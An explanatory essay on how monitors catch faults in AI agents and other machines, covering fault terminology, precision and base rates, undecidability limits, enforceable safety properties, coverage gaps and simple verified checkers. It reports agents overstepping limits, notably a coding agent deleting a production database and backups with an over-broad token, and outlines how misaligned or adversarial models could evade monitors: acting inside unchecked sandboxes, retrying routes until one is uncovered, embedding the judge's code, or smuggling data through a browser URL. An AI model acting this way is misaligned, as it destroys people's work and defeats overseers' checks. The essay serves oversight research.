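# Machines that detect faults in other machines: whether they are feasible and what monitoring the monitors requires

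## What it means for one machine to monitor another

Machine monitoring is the use of one device or program to observe another and report its faults. Engineers have long fitted monitors to industrial machinery, aircraft and computer networks. Companies have recently begun to use them on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and sending requests. The monitor of an AI agent is often a language model too.

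Suppose an engineer asks an agent to remove duplicate records and anything left over from old tests from a customer database. The agent merges some duplicates, then issues a command to delete a table named "customers_old". A second program checks each command against the engineer's request and a short set of rules before the database executes it. One rule forbids deleting any table that the engineer has not named, so the program blocks the command.

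The agent here is the watched system, and the second program is the monitor. Deleting the table would have been a fault, meaning behaviour that departs from what the system was supposed to do, whatever the cause. The request and the rules together make up the specification, a statement of what the system may and may not do. If the company added a third program to check the monitor's decisions for mistakes, that program would be a meta-level monitor, because its watched system is itself a monitor. The term also covers a monitor of a system's own reasoning. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which an AI auditor mostly relayed the alarms it received from the level below.

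Something close to the database case has happened, but with no monitor in place. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, and its backups in a single call to the firm's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* both rely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for trying things out), ran into a problem with its credentials, and used an access token whose permissions were far broader than its purpose required. The deletion went through without any check, even a request for confirmation.

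The kind of monitor that PocketOS lacked is now an ordinary product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one, a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. The company made it the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

Monitoring a machine depends heavily on specifying what it is permitted to do. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its job. An agent that deletes the wrong table but can still do its job therefore has a fault, not a failure.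 For a boiler, "unpermitted" can mean a pressure above a stated number, but a request to tidy up includes no such number. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitoring classifier had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user's words authorised it.

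### Detection, diagnosis and intervention

A monitor can block an agent's command without knowing why the agent issued it. Engineers treat detecting a fault and diagnosing it as different tasks, and the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines the difference formally. It represents the possible faults of a system as a list f = (f₁, f₂, …, fₙ), where each entry is zero if that fault is absent. Detection is a single yes-or-no decision about whether f is different from zero. Isolation, the part of diagnosis that locates the fault, needs a separate decision for every entry, and the guide rates it as significantly more difficult. Visible symptoms can also be misleading. *Finding faults* (2021), a study of industrial systems that combine software with physical machinery, notes that they often include secondary misbehaviour, which is a consequence of the underlying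 fault rather than the root cause.

An agent's deletion of a table could have several quite different origins. Anthropic lists four for dangerous actions in general:

- The agent is overeager, and pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.
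- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

The immediate response in all four cases is to block the action. Diagnosis matters for choosing the next step, because a clearer request might correct overeagerness but would not correct a model with goals of its own.

Intervention covers whatever follows an alarm. The monitor may block an action, pause the agent, withdraw its access to a tool, pass the decision to a person or leave the agent running. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a reviewing agent that gives a reason with each denial so that the working agent can look for a safer route. In the company's internal use, the working agent found an acceptable route more than half the time. Repeated denials end the run. Some such limit seems necessary, because an agent that tries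 another way after a refusal may be complying or may be working around the block. Arora argues that a monitor should treat this pattern as a warning sign in itself.

Control engineers made these distinctions well before AI agents existed. *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis* distinguishes monitoring, which checks measurements against tolerances and alerts an operator, from automatic protection, which starts a counteraction by itself, and from supervision with fault diagnosis.

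A monitor can be very simple and still be useful. A watchdog timer, for example, is a counter, often on the same chip as the processor, that counts down to zero. A working program restarts the counter at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the counter runs out, and the circuit reboots the computer or puts the equipment into a safe state. The timer detects a fault and intervenes, but it doesn't diagnose the cause. It checks only that a signal arrives before time runs out, so it would not detect an agent that deleted every table in the database but kept restarting the counter on schedule.

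### Before, during and after a run

A monitor can check a system at different times. Before a run, it can analyse the system's program or try it on test tasks. Only this kind of check can find a fault before the system does any real work, but the monitor has to anticipate the circumstances the system will meet. That is hard when the system is an agent whose next step depends on what it finds in a database.

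Checking during a run avoids that guesswork because the monitor can examine the actual command. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's reviewer both work this way, and each action they examine waits for a verdict. By design, they examine only some actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the OpenAI system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox (an area where the agent's permissions are restricted) and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After 4 of those denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. The OpenAI team acknowledges that a model hiding its intentions might act within the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

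Anthropic's monitor is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds these so that neither a persuasive justification nor a planted instruction can influence its decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is about to cancel or made the name up.

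A monitor that reviews a run after it ends can use the full record. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use this method on their own internal agents. A monitor reads transcripts of finished work and flags suspicious ones, later filters can discard some of the flags, and human reviewers judge the rest. Such a review can detect patterns that no single action reveals, such as a long series of small attempts or coordination among several agents, but it comes too late to stop an action such as deleting a table. Engineers call the time between a fault and its recognition the fault latency, and GovAI recommends that companies publish the equivalent figure for their monitoring. How much latency is tolerable depends on whether the damage can be undone. With a good backup, an alarm the next morning may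 be soon enough, but at PocketOS the same call deleted both the data and the backups.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of real faults that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct behaviour that it flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes these as Pr(¬A | I) and Pr(A | ¬I), where I is an intrusion into a computer network and A is an alarm. Both are conditional on whether a fault is present. Someone who receives an alarm needs the reverse, Pr(I | A), the probability that the fault is real given the alarm. This is the monitor's precision, and it can be very low even when both error rates are low.

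Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more correct behaviour. A threshold could separate faulty runs from correct ones without error only if every faulty run scored higher than every correct one, and in practice the scores overlap. *RH-Detect* (2026) measured this overlap for AI monitors looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Each monitor rated transcripts from 0 to 100, with an alarm at 50, and false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The monitor with the highest rate spread its scores for transcripts without reward hacking across much of the scale, while the one with the lowest rate put nearly all of them close to zero. A threshold of 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a particular monitor uses the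 scale.

Anthropic's classifier also accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, but it does so with two stages. The first is fast and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. The second is slower and reviews only the actions the first has flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. False alarms fell and misses rose because the second stage can clear a flag but cannot add one.

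The better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which depend on how the system responds to an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 actions in a session has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. That would be intolerable if every alarm ended the session. Anthropic can accept it because the agent usually has to retry only once after an action is wrongly blocked.

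### Why most alarms can be false when faults are rare

If one run in 1,000 is faulty, a monitor that misses 5% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of correct runs will produce mostly false alarms. In 1,000,000 runs, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 faulty runs and 49,950 of the 999,000 correct ones, so only about 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms would be real. A reviewer who took five minutes on each alarm would need more than 4,200 hours to check them all.

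| | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Faulty runs missed | 50 | 50 |
| Correct runs flagged | 49,950 | 999 |
| All alarms | 50,900 | 1,949 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 48.7% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% brings precision to almost one half and the reviewer's work down to about 160 hours. Removing the misses would have achieved next to nothing: a monitor that caught all 1,000 faults and kept the 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 2.0%. The formula shows why. With b for the base rate (the share of runs that are faulty), m for the miss rate and a for the false-alarm rate,

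precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a].

When only one case in a thousand is faulty, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless the false-alarm rate is about as low as the fault rate. For nine alarms in ten to be real, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 9,500.

The result is well known in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance, and that the rate it needs may in some cases be unattainably low. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. The University of Texas lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* warn that people who receive too many false alarms may ignore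 the monitor or switch it off.

Published precision figures do not carry over to real use if the test set had a much higher proportion of faults. On 1,000 faulty and 1,000 correct runs, the monitor with 5% errors would have a precision of 95%, compared with 1.9% in the example above. Lowering the false-alarm rate also usually means missing more faults. If raising the threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and increased misses from 5% to 20%, precision would still be about 44%, but 200 faulty runs would go unnoticed instead of 50. The base rate may also be unknown, particularly for faults that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

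### Four views of what monitors can do

One view, from the theory of computation, is that no machine can correctly judge the behaviour of every other machine, however well it is built. Engineers who work with simple monitors reply that a small program can reliably check a running system against a written rule, if someone can write the rule. Those who favour AI monitors hold that only a language model can judge requests as loose as "tidy the database", and that its errors are tolerable if they can be measured. Others argue that the watched machine has access to its own internal states, so it could report faults that no outsider can observe.

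The four views differ on how many faults AI monitors catch and whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one. They also differ on how far to trust a machine's account of its own behaviour, and how far to trust the monitor, which may need a monitor of its own that could miss the same faults. All four must account for monitored systems that can change themselves or the programs that monitor them.

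## The case that no machine can judge every other machine

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever, however much time and computing power are available. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. His result also limits monitors, because a program that could always tell in advance whether an agent will commit a fault could be used to solve the halting problem.

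### From the halting problem to a perfect judge

Suppose there is a perfect judge, a program that reads any agent's code and input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the agent will ever delete a certain database. The argument that no such program can exist has five steps.

1. Take any program P and any input x. P might be searching for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, so that nobody knows whether it will ever stop.
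2. Build an agent that first runs P on x, sealed off from the database, and then deletes the database.
3. The agent reaches the deletion only if P stops, so it commits the fault exactly when P halts on x.
4. Give this agent to the judge. The verdict "faulty" means that P halts, and the verdict "safe" means that P runs forever.
5. The same construction works for every P and x, so the judge would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, so the perfect judge does not exist.

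Simulating the agent settles the question only if P stops. If P stops after an hour, an hour of simulation will reveal the deletion, but if P is still running after a year, the observer still can't tell whether it will stop later.

A better judge would fail too, because an adversarial model can contain a copy of the judge's code. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model. The model runs the judge on itself, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if the verdict is "faulty", so the judge is wrong either way.

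Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. One example is "never sends customer data outside the company". A simple search can still settle whether a program contains the word DELETE, because that property concerns the program's text.

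In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply both results to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They ask whether a program R, given the state of the world D as input, will harm humans. Their proof uses a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary computation and then a harmful procedure, just as the agent above runs P and then deletes the database. Containing R means letting it run if and only if it will do no harm, so a general method of containment would have to determine whether any given program will do harm, which no algorithm can always do.

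Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to AI by also assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program. If so, the difficulty arises even for a single known machine, because predicting its behaviour on every input would mean predicting the behaviour of every program it might run.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that engineers do not need to judge arbitrary programs. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about confining powerful AI, also notes that the containment proof covers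 only arbitrary programs.

CSER disputes the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, arguing that designers could build one that couldn't. Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered such restrictions and rejected them. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for narrow classes of programs such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within such limits.

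This is a practical question for coding agents, which routinely run programs they have just written, usually in a language that can express any computation. A train scheduler never needs to do this, but forbidding coding agents from doing it would make them much less useful.

CSER also argues that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. An agent that misreads a request is therefore unlikely to produce a copy of its own judge by accident. The argument is less reassuring if the agent is trying to evade its monitor or following an attacker's planted instructions.

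### Refusing whatever the judge cannot clear

A judge does not have to return a correct verdict on every agent if it may refuse the ones it cannot clear. Such a judge can have a miss rate of zero, most simply by refusing every agent.

A judge that always answers and never clears a faulty agent must sometimes raise a false alarm by refusing a harmless one. Otherwise it would be the perfect judge that the theorem rules out. It must refuse infinitely many harmless agents, because a finite list of exceptions could be added to its code to make it perfect. Undecidability does not determine how often those agents would come up in practice.

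Some working systems use refusal in this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program must attach a proof that it obeys a stated policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and refuses to run any program without a valid proof, even a harmless one.

This works well when the policy is precise, for example that a program may not write outside its own area of memory. A compiler can produce the proof automatically for some such policies. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what "tidy the database" permits, so an agent's supplier would have nothing definite to prove.

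### Limits on running time

Real agents do not run forever. If a company stops every agent after a million steps, a judge can simulate those steps and see whether the fault occurs, so the question is decidable, at least for one known input.

Judging an agent safe for every input it might receive takes a prohibitive amount of computation. With inputs of L bits, there are 2^L cases to check. Melo and colleagues suggest that a number like 2^80 might still be tractable, but 80 bits is only ten characters of plain text. The request "clean up old branches" has 21 characters, or 168 bits, and there are about 4 × 10^50 possible inputs of that length. An agent also reads files and web pages as it works, and a judge that decides beforehand would have to allow for all their possible contents.

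Methods that avoid listing every case also have limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews the known results for neural networks. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Agarwal showed in 2026 that deciding whether a network has a given alignment property over all its inputs is at least as hard. These results describe the worst case, so a verifier may still be fast on many particular networks.

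### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and conclude that developers should change what they build rather than try to judge arbitrary AI systems. Developers would start from components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. Every system built this way would then have the same properties.

Melo and colleagues consider halting the most important property. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations for each output. A second program, which they call a judge function, J(i, o), can then check the output. It returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless default, so no unacceptable output leaves the system, without anyone having to verify the network itself.

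Agents complicate this because they call a model repeatedly. Each call may finish while the loop around it continues indefinitely, and a function that judges one output at a time cannot guarantee anything about the whole sequence. An agent could copy a table, delete the original and then delete the copy, with each command acceptable by itself. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the loop to end after a fixed number of steps. They also propose a utility function, a numerical score for the system's results, in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the stronger guarantee because the penalty ends the run only if the system acts to maximise that score.

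They state that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned. Deciding may take an impractical amount of resources. Someone also still has to write the judge function, and they call this the main difficulty in practice.

### What a monitor can enforce during a run

A monitor that filters each output during a run can prevent the deletion in the halting proof. It can let the agent run P for any length of time and block the delete command if the agent ever issues it, so it doesn't have to predict whether P will halt.

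Undecidability is a problem again if the monitor has to predict consequences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof that no general method can decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. The effect of a command to delete a named table is clear from the command itself, but when a command runs an unfamiliar script, the monitor must either predict what the script will do or check the script's own commands as they arrive.

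Monitoring a machine while it runs also has limits that do not depend on the halting problem. These limits vary with the kind of rule the monitor is meant to enforce, and computer scientists distinguish three kinds.

A **safety property** requires that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Any run that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable step, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation. In symbols, where P(σ) means that run σ obeys the rule and σ′ is a finite opening part of σ,

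if P(σ) is false, then some σ′ exists such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with σ′.

A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who pays receives the service. No finite record can show that a run has violated the property, because the service might still arrive later. Formally, every finite run σ has some continuation τ that satisfies the property P, so that P(τ) is true.

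A **hyperproperty** is a property of a set of runs. Suppose an agent answers letters from staff and must not reveal anything about a confidential list of redundancies. A bland reply might still leak information about the list if the agent would have replied differently had the list been different. Whether it does depends on the agent's replies in other possible runs, which no single run contains.

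Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes just the steps of one run and can only stop the system. Such a monitor judges each run in isolation, which excludes hyperproperties such as the rule about the list. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, which excludes the rule about paying customers. It also cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the run might end before they do.

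The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but stopping the program cannot prevent a violation because time keeps passing. The monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds.

PocketOS needed only a safety property, a rule against deleting production data without confirmation. Such a rule is broken at one identifiable call, so a monitor able to block that call could have enforced it. But Schneider's conditions for enforcement are demanding. The monitor must see every relevant action and be able to stop the system, and the system must be unable to tamper with the monitor. The rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

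A monitor that cannot enforce one rule can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. For example, it can forbid the agent to send any letters after opening the list of redundancies. This stops the agent from leaking the list by letter, but it also blocks harmless letters, so the monitor again raises false alarms.

More powerful monitors can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable member of a class of rules that includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. For example, a monitor could enforce a rule that every deletion must come with a backup by holding each deletion until the agent has made the backup, then releasing both. Even this monitor observes only one run. Testers can look for violations of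 some hyperproperties by running copies of an agent with different confidential lists and comparing the letters, but this is separate from monitoring the agent at work.

### Gaps between a monitor and the system it watches

A recent argument against separate monitors concerns Schneider's condition that the monitor must see every relevant action. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares everything an AI system can do with everything its controls cover. Different teams usually define the two and change them at different times, so they stop matching. This leaves some actions without controls and some controls for actions the system cannot perform.

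McCann's example is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens it in the browser, which no filter covers. Each new tool adds more such combinations, and McCann concludes that a monitor separate from the system will always leave some of them uncovered.

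McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, proposes instead to give the agent's code no direct means of acting on the world. The code can only produce structured requests, and a single gateway checks each request and carries it out or refuses it. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check, because the gateway examines the form of a request and does not predict the behaviour of the program that made it. McCann reports machine-checked proofs for a system of this design. He acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding and that the gateway would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

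McCann's claim that monitors must leave gaps depends partly on his definitions. He classes a system that can block every action as a gateway rather than a monitor. His argument is therefore strongest against monitors that only read logs or cover some of an agent's tools, and weaker against one that already stands between the agent and all of its tools.

A gateway would not solve the browser example by itself either, because it would receive the request to open the web address but would still have to recognise customer data in the encoded text. Complete coverage also would not have prevented most of the misses Anthropic examined, since its classifier had checked those commands and misjudged only whether the user had authorised them.

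### How coverage gaps accumulate

McCann also argues that small gaps become serious over a long task. If a monitor covers 99% of actions and the gaps are independent, the chance that it covers all of n actions is 0.99^n. This is about 37% for 100 actions and about 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of covering all of 100 actions, the monitor would need to cover each one with a probability of about 99.99%.

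The 99% is an illustration, not a measurement, and independence is a strong assumption. It would be reasonable if each action used a fresh route to the outside world, chosen without regard to what the monitor covers. Agents tend to use the same few tools many times, and a tool is usually either covered or not. Suppose that each route has a 1% chance of being uncovered and that an agent spreads its 100 actions over a limited number of routes:

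| Different routes used in 100 actions | Chance that the monitor covers all 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 99% |

Every row averages one uncovered action per task. With many routes, isolated gaps are spread over most tasks. With a single route, 99 tasks in 100 have no gap, and in the remaining one the monitor covers none of the actions. OpenAI's reviewing agent, with its unexamined sandbox, is closer to the single-route case.

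An uncovered action is also usually harmless. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, and faults are no more common where coverage is missing, the chance of an uncovered fault in 100 independent actions is about 0.1%. This estimate does not hold if the agent is looking for a gap in coverage. An agent that tries another route after each refusal will tend to end up on one that the monitor does not cover, and one such route may be enough to cause harm. McCann's 63% could be too low for such an agent.

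### What the theorems leave possible

The undecidability results rule out a judge that is correct about every program and always answers in finite time. They still allow a proof that a particular program is safe, or a judge that never misses a fault but rejects some harmless agents. Schneider's theorem also allows a monitor to enforce many useful prohibitions exactly, provided that it can recognise and stop the forbidden act.

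None of these theorems predicts the error rate of an actual monitor. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the error rate can at best be arbitrarily small, but never zero. They point out that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees of safety and are, for practical purposes, confident in them. They doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, where one missed fault might be catastrophic. A monitor with a small and well-measured miss rate may be enough for a company whose database has a good backup.

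## The case for simple monitors that check a written rule

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that the product is 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051, and for numbers with hundreds of digits the difference becomes enormous. Engineers who favour simple monitors rely on this difference. They argue that a program small enough for people to verify can monitor a machine that nobody understands, because the program checks only the machine's output.

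Proof-carrying code relies on the same asymmetry. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof. People then need to understand only those lines, not the program or its proof. Checking one output or one step also avoids the undecidability results.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

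The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one of the clearest examples in the 1970s. His test checks a program that multiplies matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Given two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns, the program returns a matrix C that should equal their product, AB. The ordinary way to compute AB takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about 3n²:

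1. Pick a random vector r, a list of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

The test needs less computation because it multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, at n² multiplications each, and never computes AB. For n = 10,000, one trial takes 300 million multiplications, while recomputing the product would take a trillion.

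If C is correct, the two results always agree, so the test raises no false alarms as long as the arithmetic is exact. A wrong C can pass by luck. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
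| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The chance of missing an error is at most one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The corresponding entry of Dr is d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes that entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero and hide the error.

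Repeating the test with 20 independent vectors cuts the chance of a miss to at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For n = 10,000, that takes 6 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the work of recomputing the product.

An error rate measured on test cases, such as the one Anthropic reports for its classifier, may change when the cases change. Freivalds' bound comes from the checker's random choices, so it applies to every wrong answer, including one from a program designed to cheat. The bound depends on keeping r secret until the program has answered, because a dishonest program that knew r could easily construct a wrong matrix that passes.

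### Program checkers

Few problems have a shortcut as neat as this one. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a more general method in which the checker runs the program again on related inputs and tests whether the answers fit together. Let P be a program that should compute a function f, let x be the input and let k be a number that sets the level of confidence. A program checker has to meet two conditions:

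- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

One of their examples is a program that determines whether two networks of points and lines, G and H, are the same network with different labels. If the program answers that they are different, the checker tests the answer by secretly picking G or H at random, shuffling its labels and running the program again to compare the shuffled network with G. If G and H really are different, a correct program will find a match exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks just like a shuffled copy of H, so the program can do no better than guess which one was picked, and each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing the error. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing it below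 one in a million.

If the program classifies the networks as the same, the checker runs it several more times to work out which point in G corresponds to which point in H, then compares the lines directly. The checker doesn't have to solve the original problem unaided or examine the program's code in either case.

A program checker covers less than a formal proof does. According to a project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, a checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for one output, whereas formal verification proves before a program runs that it is correct on all inputs. A checker can also reject a correct answer, because neither condition in its definition covers a program that is right about the user's input x but wrong about another input the checker tried. Such a rejection does reflect a real fault in the program.

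The main restriction is that f must have an exact definition. Mathematicians agree on what it means for two networks to be the same, but an agent that tidies a database has no exactly defined function to compute. Simple monitors for agents therefore usually check a narrower rule about what the agent may do.

### A rule as a small state machine

Take the rule "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside until approval". An engineer can turn it into a state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. This one starts in a state called Open:

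| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends something outside | A manager approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Move to Restricted | Stay in Open | Stay in Open |
| Restricted | Stay in Restricted | Move to Violation | Move to Open |

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. The monitor reads the agent's actions one at a time, looks up the current state and the event in the table, and ignores any event that is not there. Here is a short log:

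| Step | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent emails a supplier | Open |
| 2 | The agent reads the list of redundancies, which is confidential | Restricted |
| 3 | The agent reads a public price list | Restricted |
| 4 | A manager approves | Open |
| 5 | The agent emails the supplier again | Open |
| 6 | The agent reads the list of redundancies again | Restricted |
| 7 | The agent opens a page on an outside website | Violation |

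The monitor needs to store only whether the agent is currently under restriction, and each step takes one lookup, however large or complicated the agent is. A person can verify the whole table by checking six cases. Because the rule is a safety property, a monitor placed between the agent and its tools can also enforce it by blocking the request at step 7.

The monitor blocks requests based on what the agent has read earlier, so it does not need to understand what the agent sends. It would block the web address with hidden customer data in McCann's example, but it would also block a harmless request for a weather forecast.

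To write the table, the engineer must settle questions that the English sentence leaves open. In this version, approval given before the agent reads a file has no effect, and one approval covers every confidential file the agent has read so far. A company might prefer each approval to cover a single message or a single file. If each file needed its own approval, the monitor would have to keep a list of the files still awaiting approval.

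Errors are more likely in the code that turns the agent's activity into events. Someone has to decide which files are confidential and which actions count as sending something outside. If a colleague saves the list of redundancies under a new name without the confidential label, the agent can read the copy and email it to anyone while the monitor stays in Open.

### A simple controller in reserve

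Some machines cannot safely stop, so refusing an action is not always enough. An aircraft whose flight software fails in mid-air has to keep flying. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a design for such machines called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and switches to the simple one when the complex one is about to go wrong. In a doctoral dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) writes that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

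Sha illustrates the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but prevent it from changing, adding or deleting any. A checker then goes through the finished list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program. The ban on deleting items is essential because an empty list would pass any check of its order.

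Flight commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The monitor accepts a command only if the next state will be inside R, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. It accepts any command that passes this test, even a poor one.

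A monitor that waits for a drone to collide detects the fault too late to prevent it, so it has to enforce the rule that the drone must always be able to stop in time. For example, a drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with a simple backup controller that can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone may travel another metre before the next check, so the backup has to take over while at least 11 metres remain.

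Aviation engineers often call this arrangement runtime assurance. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of control software. The normal controller, which Boeing developed for the 777, is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

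Sha also describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level in the aviation software standard DO-178B. It takes commands from a flight guidance system so complex that it can reach only Level C, yet the flight control system as a whole has to meet Level A. A hospital patient who controls a morphine pump is a component that nobody can verify, and the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button.

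Sha calls software simple when little about it remains to be checked, so a long program can qualify if engineers have already verified it and can use it unchanged. Faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them, and the simple controller must act in time. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo says that a reliable core of this kind matters more than having several differently built components. Dividing a development budget among several versions can make a system less reliable.

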